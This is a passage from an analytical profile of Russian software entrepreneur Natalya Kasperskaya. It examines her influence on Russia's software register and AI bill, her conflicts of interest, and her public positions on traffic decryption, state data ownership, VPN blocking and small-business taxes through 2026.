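After many Western suppliers left in 2022, ARPP published a catalogue of Russian replacements for foreign products, building on a survey of Russian software it had made by 2014. The state also began to regulate which software public bodies used, not just what they bought. A presidential decree of March 2022 banned state bodies from using foreign software on their most important critical infrastructure, starting in January 2025. A further law, in force since 1 March 2026, changed the rules on which programs may run on critical infrastructure and in state information systems, according to an April 2026 note by the law firm KKMP.

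Supervision by the industry, half of Kasperskaya's original idea, may matter less in the next stage. On 28 November 2025 the government approved new rules for the register and added a list of "trusted" software, according to a note to rights holders from the law firm Pepeliaev Group. Programs on this list must meet higher security standards. It is a little surprising that this took ten years, since the register was meant partly to reduce security risks. Greenatom, a company in the state nuclear group Rosatom, and four organisations that the digital ministry has not named are to choose the programs. The list was due on 1 March 2026, but in September the ministry was still promising it by the end of the year, according to CNews' *Минцифры запустит реестр доверенного ПО до конца года* (2026) ("Digital ministry to launch register of trusted software by year end"). In October the ministry proposed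 the requirements, and Sostav's *Минцифры предложило требования к доверенному ПО* (2026) ("Digital ministry proposes requirements for trusted software") reported that one was that programs have no known, unfixed vulnerabilities.

### Her seats on industry and state bodies

The communications ministry ignored software firms in the 1990s but later gave Kasperskaya a seat on its expert council. The table lists her main posts other than chair of ARPP. Several dates are approximate because biographies give no dates for those posts.

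| Body | Dates | Type | What it could do | Her part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-German Chamber of Commerce | 2008–2012 | Industry | Represent companies | Board member |
| Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs | Unclear | Industry | Lobby for big business | Board member |
| ARPP's information-security committee | 2017 or later | Industry | Agree on proposals | Head |
| Education ministry's working party on computing | 2009–2011 | State | Advise on a federal research programme | Head |
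| Skolkovo Foundation's grant committee | After 2010 | State-backed | Rule on grants to start-ups | Member |
| Supervisory board of Skoltech, Skolkovo's university | After 2011 | State-backed | Oversee the university | Member |
| Expert council on Russian software | From about 2016 | State | Give opinions on applications to the register | Member |
| Presidential administration's group on "IT and Sovereignty" | 2016 | State | Draft proposals | Head, according to the Russian press |
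| Digital Economy programme's working group on information security | From 2017 | Joint | Draft measures for the government to approve | Head |
| Federation Council working group on AI | 2025 | State | Draft a bill | Member |

Kasperskaya's first industry post of this kind was a seat on the board of the Russian-German Chamber of Commerce, which was not specifically concerned with Russian software. She was one of only two representatives of Russian business on the board. Kaspersky Lab's *Natalya Kaspersky elected to board of the Russian-German Chamber of Commerce* (2008) called the chamber the largest foreign business community in Russia.

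The Skolkovo grant committee came closest of the state bodies to making decisions, since it ruled on applications for the foundation's money. The expert council influenced decisions on individual products, but the ministry decided what entered the register, and the other bodies could only make proposals.

Kasperskaya held two posts connected with the Digital Economy programme, which the government adopted in 2017 to set national goals for digital technology. One was in the programme itself. The other was at ARPP, which set up its own information-security committee as part of the initiative and elected her to lead it, according to InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky Leads InfoSec Committee at 'Domestic Software'*. ARPP's committee could tell the government what software makers wanted, but it had no official powers.

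In 2025 Kasperskaya joined a working group to restrict risky uses of generative AI, organised by Vladimir Kozhin, a member of the Federation Council, Russia's upper house of parliament. By her account, the group's bill did not restrict development of the technology but limited its use in education, public administration and the writing of laws. It also introduced "trusted AI", under which systems would need approval from the security service FSB, the information-security regulator FSTEC and a research consortium that includes more than ten companies developing AI.

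The group presented the bill to Vladimir Putin on 9 December 2025, and he supported it. The digital ministry then spent half a year rewriting it. The version that reached the lower house in June 2026 promoted the use of AI and contained no such limits. It replaced "trusted" AI with "sovereign" AI, which Kasperskaya said meant little more than AI made on Russian territory. She complained on her Telegram channel that the bill had not gone through public hearings and would mainly help Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber.

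ComNews also quoted Artem Karpov, operations director of the firm ArchiTech AI, who would not say that the ministry had written the bill for particular companies. But he agreed that rules built around national foundation models would strengthen the largest firms, which already have the computing power and the data. Kasperskaya's objection to "sovereign" AI is fair, since where a system was made doesn't show whether it is safe. The same objection could be made to the 2015 register, which listed programs based on who owned them and not on whether they were secure.

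Her best-known success came through personal access to Putin rather than a committee. Maria Kolomychenko, a reporter for The Bell, said on a Meduza podcast that Kasperskaya told Putin at a meeting with entrepreneurs in the mid-2010s that the IT industry would lose some of its privileges the following year. A few days later the government dropped the plan, over the finance ministry's strong objections. bne IntelliNews, which repeats the story, adds that she regularly attends Kremlin meetings open only to selected entrepreneurs. The timing suggests she made a difference, but this is one journalist's account, and others were presumably lobbying for the same thing.

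### The conflict of interest

Kasperskaya controls InfoWatch, which sells security software to state bodies, and she has advised the state on which software to buy and how to protect its data. The objection is that she helps shape rules from which her company profits.

The register is the most visible example but perhaps not the most serious. InfoWatch benefits when public buyers have to avoid foreign products, but so do its Russian competitors. The problem with the expert council is narrower, because a software maker who sits on it may have to assess a rival's product or their own. No source records whether Kasperskaya recused herself in such cases.

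She could gain more from rules on which threats organisations must protect against. In her 2010 interview she complained that the personal data law left out leak protection. Several years later, the ARPP committee she led held its first meeting at InfoWatch's Moscow office. The committee's priorities included common standards for the Russian security industry and a model of the IT threats facing the economy. If such a model includes leaks by employees as a major threat, and regulators adopt it, more organisations will need DLP software.

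The AI bill involves another of her businesses, the chatbot maker Nanosemantics. She complained that the ministry was favouring Yandex and Sber, which are larger competitors of Nanosemantics.

Neither Kasperskaya nor ARPP appears to have answered the objection directly. The nearest thing to an answer is her 2014 explanation of why the industry and the ministry should both be involved in the register. The industry could be relied on to keep foreign companies out, she said, while the ministry would provide a formal procedure and legitimacy. This is a reasonable argument for having competitors check for foreign firms posing as Russian. It is much weaker when the applicant is a new Russian firm, which established companies might also prefer to keep out.

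Some of her statements are hard to explain by self-interest alone. In the same 2010 interview, she called the personal data law premature, arguing that criminals could not make money from most Russians' data, even though she sold data protection. She also objected that the agencies writing the law's requirements were the ones checking compliance, which created "all the preconditions for abuse". A similar concern arises when a software maker helps write the rules for its own market. There is no evidence that she had a particular rule changed for InfoWatch alone, but the public record of these bodies is too limited to rule it out.

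## Public positions on surveillance, internet blocking and taxes

Kasperskaya's remarks about surveillance, internet blocking and taxes reached a much wider public than her work on registers and tax breaks, which interested mainly the software industry. The remarks often spread through second-hand reports. Once in 2016 and twice in 2026, she later complained of being misquoted, apologised or issued a denial, so her exact words and who reported them matter.

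### The decryption dispute of 2016

The Yarovaya law, an anti-terrorism package that Russia adopted in July 2016, obliged telecoms operators to store users' messages, photos and videos for six months and metadata, such as the time and date of a call, for three years. Operators put the cost at 2.2 trillion roubles. On 21 September *Kommersant* reported that the FSB was working on a different method and wanted to decrypt traffic as it crossed the network and search it for words such as "bomb" (summarised in English in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Considers Real-time Online Surveillance to Replace Mass Data Storage*).

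Storing all traffic lets investigators consult it later, but they cannot read encrypted messages without the key. Real-time decryption would open everyone's traffic, including that of people nobody suspected. According to The Interpreter's *IT Developer Kasparskaya Supports Government Decryption of Russian Internet* (2016), the ministries involved preferred to decrypt only the messages of people who had already attracted police attention.

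Decrypting the traffic is the hard part. When someone in Moscow checks their webmail, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. The browser accepts it only if a trusted authority has signed it. Meduza's *The FSB wants to decipher Russia's Internet traffic* (2016) described equipment that would sit between the browser and the site, decrypt what the site sent, encrypt it again with a certificate from a Russian authority and pass it on. NCC Group, a British security firm, explained that this works once the user's device trusts the eavesdropper's certificate. The FSB would therefore have needed both interception equipment on the networks and a certificate that people's devices accepted. In 2015, Kazakhstan told internet users to install a government certificate, then withdrew the demand.

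On 26 September, Kasperskaya, a member of the presidential administration's "IT and Sovereignty" group, answered a question from *Kommersant* at a business conference. Meduza's *Kremlin advisor confirms ongoing 'work' on decoding Russia's Internet traffic* reported that she had confirmed the work on decryption and thought the initiative absolutely right. But in the fuller quotation that The Interpreter translated, she endorsed something narrower, saying that "the demand to submit the certificate is absolutely the right thing". She said that the FSB and the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, were lobbying for websites to hand over their certificates. She added that part of the internet was outside the country's control and that this was wrong.

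She then told the radio station BFM that the media had distorted her words. The Moscow Times reported her complaint that the newspaper had "twisted" them. Neither report identifies the words she objected to.

Kasperskaya was right that approving of a demand for certificates is different from approving of a plan to scan everyone's traffic, but the distinction is small. A site's certificate is public, and every visitor's browser receives a copy. The demand makes sense only if the site also hands over the matching secret key, which would let an agency impersonate the site and read what its users send. She had therefore endorsed giving the state the means to decrypt traffic, whatever she thought about how widely to use it.

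This was also close to existing law, and so less radical than the headlines suggested. On 19 July the FSB had adopted rules for obtaining decoding information from online services (Richter, 2016, *FSB details new rules for telecom sector*). Companies that refused to decode data at the FSB's request already faced fines of up to 1 million roubles.

Officials distanced themselves from her. Vadim Ampelonsky of Roskomnadzor, whom The Interpreter wrongly calls the head of the agency, said the agency was not involved. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talk of harsher state control was untrue. Leonid Volkov, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, compared her to a lock manufacturer advertising drills. He also accused her and Ashmanov of developing traffic-inspection and text-analysis software that they hoped to sell to the government. Text analysis was InfoWatch's main technology,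 so the motive is plausible, but The Interpreter's account of Volkov's posts mentions no contract or bid.

The Moscow Times had written in September that the Kremlin would drop the storage requirement in favour of real-time decryption. The Kremlin kept the requirement, which took effect in July 2018.

### Who should own personal data

Two months after the decryption dispute, Kasperskaya gave the state news agency TASS an interview that is the source of the frequent claim that she wants citizens' personal data to belong to the state. The Moscow Times reported it in English on 30 November in *Russian Internet Data Should Belong to the State, Says Top Tech CEO* (2016), which credits the newspaper *Vedomosti*. "I believe that data should be owned by the state," she said, arguing that users had already sent it into the digital sphere and that what they had written no longer belonged to them once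 it was on the internet.

The data included search queries, photographs and location records. She wanted to keep it from foreign companies, which could use it to work out Russians' political preferences. The proposal covered what people had already put online, and the published quotations don't extend it to files they had kept private. She didn't say whether ownership would let the state read the data, license companies to use it, or only forbid its export.

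Even if people give up ownership of a photograph by uploading it, as she argues, that doesn't make the state the new owner. The company that runs the website has a more obvious claim. She seems to have assumed that either the Russian state or an American company would end up with the data, which made the choice easy for her.

In June 2016 the head of Roskomnadzor, Aleksandr Zharov, had suggested a similar idea, a "national big data operator" to control how companies used Russians' data, according to Global Voices' *Russia Mulls A 'National Big Data Operator' to Control Internet User Data* (2016). Russia had also just blocked LinkedIn for failing to store Russians' data in the country. Kasperskaya supported bringing data to Russia but warned that the storage law could end in a "battle with Google and Facebook".

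Her other statements on privacy are harder to reconcile with state ownership of data. PLUSworld's *Natalia Kasperskaya stands for 'digital code'* reports, without giving a date, that she called for a comprehensive "digital code" in remarks to the newspaper *Izvestia*. It would include laws on digital identity, privacy and the circulation of user data. She said the state must protect citizens' privacy, but she listed privacy violations by government authorities among the abuses, alongside fraud, blackmail and intrusive advertising. Such violations would be harder to prevent if the state owned everyone's data.

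She has been more consistent about how much privacy individuals can expect. In 2016 she said that anyone who carried a mobile phone had given up their privacy. In February 2021 she told the state broadcaster RT that even encrypted apps could not guarantee protection, and that the safest course was to keep sensitive data offline (RT's *There's no anonymity anymore*). This is sensible advice from someone who sells leak protection, but it does little to justify letting the state collect the data.

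### The bank outage of April 2026

By 2026 Russia had much more control over its part of the internet. A 2019 law required internet providers to install centrally managed filtering devices, known by the Russian initials TSPU. Mass installation began in 2020, according to the analytical site Re: Russia. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska, 2026) reports that in the first half of April 2026 the authorities blocked the messenger Telegram almost completely and stepped up action against virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN gets past the blocks by sending a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere.

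On the morning of 3 April, customers of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had trouble making payments, withdrawing cash and opening the bank's app. VTB and T-Bank customers reported similar problems. By noon, Sberbank said it had restored all its services, according to The Moscow Times' *Mass Outage Hits Sberbank and Other Major Russian Lenders* (2026).

Kasperskaya wrote on her Telegram channel that Roskomnadzor, not an enemy or foreign hackers, had "brought down half the services on Runet", the Russian internet, in its frenzy to stop people getting round the blocks. She soon apologised for her "hasty conclusions" after Roskomnadzor's head, Andrei Lipov, told her that the fault lay in Sberbank's own services.

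Her first explanation may well have been right. Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) reported that attempts to block VPNs had overloaded the filtering systems. According to heise online's *Russia blocks messengers and VPNs*, new filters had blocked payment traffic along with the VPNs.

Both are plausible, because a filter cannot identify with certainty which encrypted connections are VPNs. If 200 of 10,000 connections are VPNs, a filter that recognises 90 per cent of them and mistakes 2 per cent of the rest for VPNs will block 180 VPNs and 196 ordinary connections. More than half of the blocked connections are then harmless, and some could be between a bank and its cash machines. Overload would instead slow or drop traffic that the filter had no reason to block.

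Apostol (2026) reported in *Russian Banking Outage Disrupts Financial Services, Possibly Due to VPN Blocking* that the official explanation was a routing problem inside the bank that handles most card payments. This would explain why cards stopped working in shops and on public transport. It explains less well why customers of other banks had trouble at the same time, though some may have been trying to send money to Sberbank accounts.

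Lipov ran the agency Kasperskaya had accused, so he was not a neutral witness. Roskomnadzor also demanded that news outlets delete reports blaming it, according to Meduza's *Russia's internet regulator blames Rostelecom network fault for widespread outages* (2026). Kasperskaya's apology shows that she accepted his account or thought it wise to do so, but it doesn't establish what caused the outage.

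### The FSB remark and the damage to developers

In early May, the independent business outlet The Bell reported that Kasperskaya had met officers of the FSB's Second Service, a political branch that had taken over supervision of internet blocking. A source in the IT industry claimed she had said afterwards that "they have absolutely no idea how networks, the internet, or technology work", a remark Meduza put in its headline.

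On 10 May Kasperskaya wrote that she had not met the FSB, though reports differ slightly on what else she said. According to Meduza, she said she had requested a meeting with the Second Service but nobody had contacted her. bne IntelliNews quotes her as saying that she had only discussed a possible meeting with a few colleagues, "in a hypothetical context".

The remark cannot be reliably attributed to her, because it comes from one anonymous source, who tied it to a meeting that she says never happened. She may have said something like it, since she did not deny having a low opinion of the blocking and wrote that a conversation with the Second Service "would have been worthwhile".

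In the same reply she was amused that people had cast her as the leader of Russia's "digital resistance", since she had always considered herself "a statist and a patriot". A statist in this sense believes in a strong state but can still think that a particular agency does its job badly. bne IntelliNews translates the word as "pro-government", which makes her criticism look more like a change of sides than it was. The same profile says that she and Ashmanov had supported a "sovereign internet" separated from the global network, but it does not quote her on this. If she did support it, she was complaining about how the state used powers she had wanted it to have.

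Sources told The Bell that, by Kasperskaya's account, the blocking kept breaking InfoWatch's infrastructure because it was "completely random". Her staff lost access to software updates and to foreign repositories, the online collections from which programmers download ready-made components. Many foreign development tools refuse connections from Russian addresses, so almost all her developers used VPNs, which Russia was now blocking.

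According to The Bell's sources, Roskomnadzor offered to put the addresses of InfoWatch's VPN on a list of permitted services. Kasperskaya refused because she thought that InfoWatch was already close to coming under sanctions and that disclosing the addresses would make it easier for foreign sites to identify the company and block it.

Other developers had the same difficulties. In June, CNews' *Удар по своим. Блокировки VPN уничтожают российскую ИТ-отрасль* (2026) ("Friendly fire: VPN blocking is destroying the Russian IT industry") reported that programmers could not reach foreign repositories. The report supports the general complaint, but the details about InfoWatch come only from The Bell's sources. The loss of access is also a problem for import substitution, because a program can qualify as Russian for the software register and still depend on foreign components.

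### Whether her criticism changed anything

bne IntelliNews concluded in May 2026 that Kasperskaya had little influence over internet control and could only express the public's growing unhappiness. Events since then mostly bear this out.

On 15 April, within two weeks of Kasperskaya's first complaint, more than 20 of Russia's largest platforms began restricting users who had a VPN switched on, according to IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services*. The authorities had threatened to revoke the IT accreditation of companies that refused to help with the blocking (IntelliNews' *Russian authorities crack down on VPN use*). Accreditation gives companies tax breaks, which the industry had lobbied to keep, and gives their staff cheaper mortgages and deferral of military service.

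The blocking continued through the autumn. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *VPN ещё работает?* ("Is your VPN still working?") that Insikt Group, a research unit of the security company Recorded Future, expected further restrictions and more disruption to apps and businesses, but thought complete isolation of the Russian internet unlikely in the near future. On 24 November, the analyst Eldar Murtazin described another wave of mass VPN blocking in AiF's *Муртазин сообщил о новых массовых блокировках VPN-сервисов* (2026) ("Murtazin reports new mass blocking of VPN services"). On 2 December, VPN administrators said blocks now came faster, according to Antipov (2026) in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* ("One minute for 19 IP addresses: VPN administrators on how blocking has accelerated").

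Still, the verdict is slightly too harsh. The head of Roskomnadzor explained himself to her personally, and his agency reportedly offered her company an exemption. Most critics of the blocking get neither. But these were favours to one well-connected businesswoman and did not change the policy. She may also have achieved something that has not become public, though anything substantial should have shown up by December as a pause in the blocking or a wider exemption.

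The change of supervisor probably explains much of her failure. The FSB units that used to oversee the IT industry employed people the industry considered technically competent, and an argument about broken repositories might have persuaded them. The Second Service, which replaced them, specialises in political cases. The founder of one IT company told The Bell that Putin would back Kasperskaya on some economic matters, but that she could not compete with the security services once they called something a security issue. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet?*, argued that the state had chosen complete ideological control of the internet and was prepared to accept the damage. If so, warning officials about the damage was unlikely to change their minds.

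Kasperskaya kept speaking out after the denial. In another Telegram post, she warned the authorities, whom she wants to remain in charge, that "ill-considered digital pressure" naturally provokes resistance. She wrote that people were used to certain mobile services and somebody had decided to take them away without explanation. The resistance had no leaders yet, she said, but everyone would suffer if it acquired them.

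Her position on artificial intelligence also combines support for state control with complaints about how officials exercise it. In 2025 she took part in the Federation Council's working group, whose version of the bill would have made "trusted" AI systems subject to approval by the FSB, among others. In December 2025 she was therefore backing a larger technical role for the FSB, whose handling of the internet she was questioning by May 2026. One of the FSB's more technical units might have handled the approvals, but the published accounts of the bill don't name one. In July 2026, as chair of ARPP, she criticised the digital ministry's rewritten bill.

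### The tax proposals of October 2026

In October 2026 Kasperskaya used Telegram to attack tax proposals from Delovaya Rossiya ("Business Russia"), a business association headed by Alexei Repik. The taxes would fall mostly outside her own industry. She wrote that she had never before seen businesspeople ask for higher taxes on themselves. She complained that the largest companies would pass the burden to others, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Oligarchowie chcą wyższych podatków, ale zapłacą najmniejsi. Rosyjska miliarderka bije na alarm* (2026) ("Oligarchs want higher taxes, but the smallest will pay. Russian billionaire sounds the alarm").

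One proposal would lower the annual revenue limit for simplified taxation from 60 million roubles to 20 million. Kasperskaya said 20 million a year, or about 1.6 million a month, is enough for up to five employees, rent and other expenses. She said such a firm can't afford an accountant but would need one under the ordinary tax system, and that many were already barely profitable.

Another proposal would abolish the "patent", a fixed payment that lets a sole trader such as a hairdresser or village shopkeeper work without paying the usual taxes. The state had introduced patents to bring these people out of the shadow economy. Kasperskaya predicted that abolishing patents would send them back to cash, and that the state would lose sight of their business altogether. Delovaya Rossiya also wanted a five-step scale of tax on individuals' income from shares, deposits, dividends and property sales.

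She proposed taxing the big state banks instead. She cited economists' estimates that the higher taxes on small firms would raise 150–200 billion roubles. The four largest state banks made a combined net profit of 2.3 trillion roubles in 2025, including 1.69 trillion at Sberbank. Ten per cent of the combined profit is 230 billion, more than the top of the estimate.

The multiplication is correct, and she could have asked for less, since a levy of 8.7 per cent would raise 200 billion. But the state owns these banks wholly or in large part, so it would be taking some of the money from itself. It holds just over half of Sberbank, which normally pays out about half its profit in dividends, so every 100 roubles of levy would cost the budget about 25 roubles in lost dividends. If the same were true of all four banks, the state would gain only about 172 billion from the 230 billion levy. That is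 roughly what the small firms would pay, but no longer clearly more.

The estimate for small firms may also be too high because, as she argued about patents, firms that close or stop declaring their income pay nothing. Her comparison makes a decent case that the state could find the money elsewhere, but not that it would have a surplus of 30–80 billion.

Kasperskaya had used similar reasoning in 2014 against the levy on software developers, arguing that it would miss the foreign giants and hit Russian firms. She had less to gain this time, because InfoWatch's 2024 revenue of 3.9 billion roubles was 195 times the proposed threshold, so the change would not affect the company directly.

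Her post attacked a business association's proposals, and her main question to the government was whether it should tax giant corporations instead of market stalls and bakeries. *Rzeczpospolita* reported huge interest in the post and overstated its significance by presenting it as a possible revolt within the elite.
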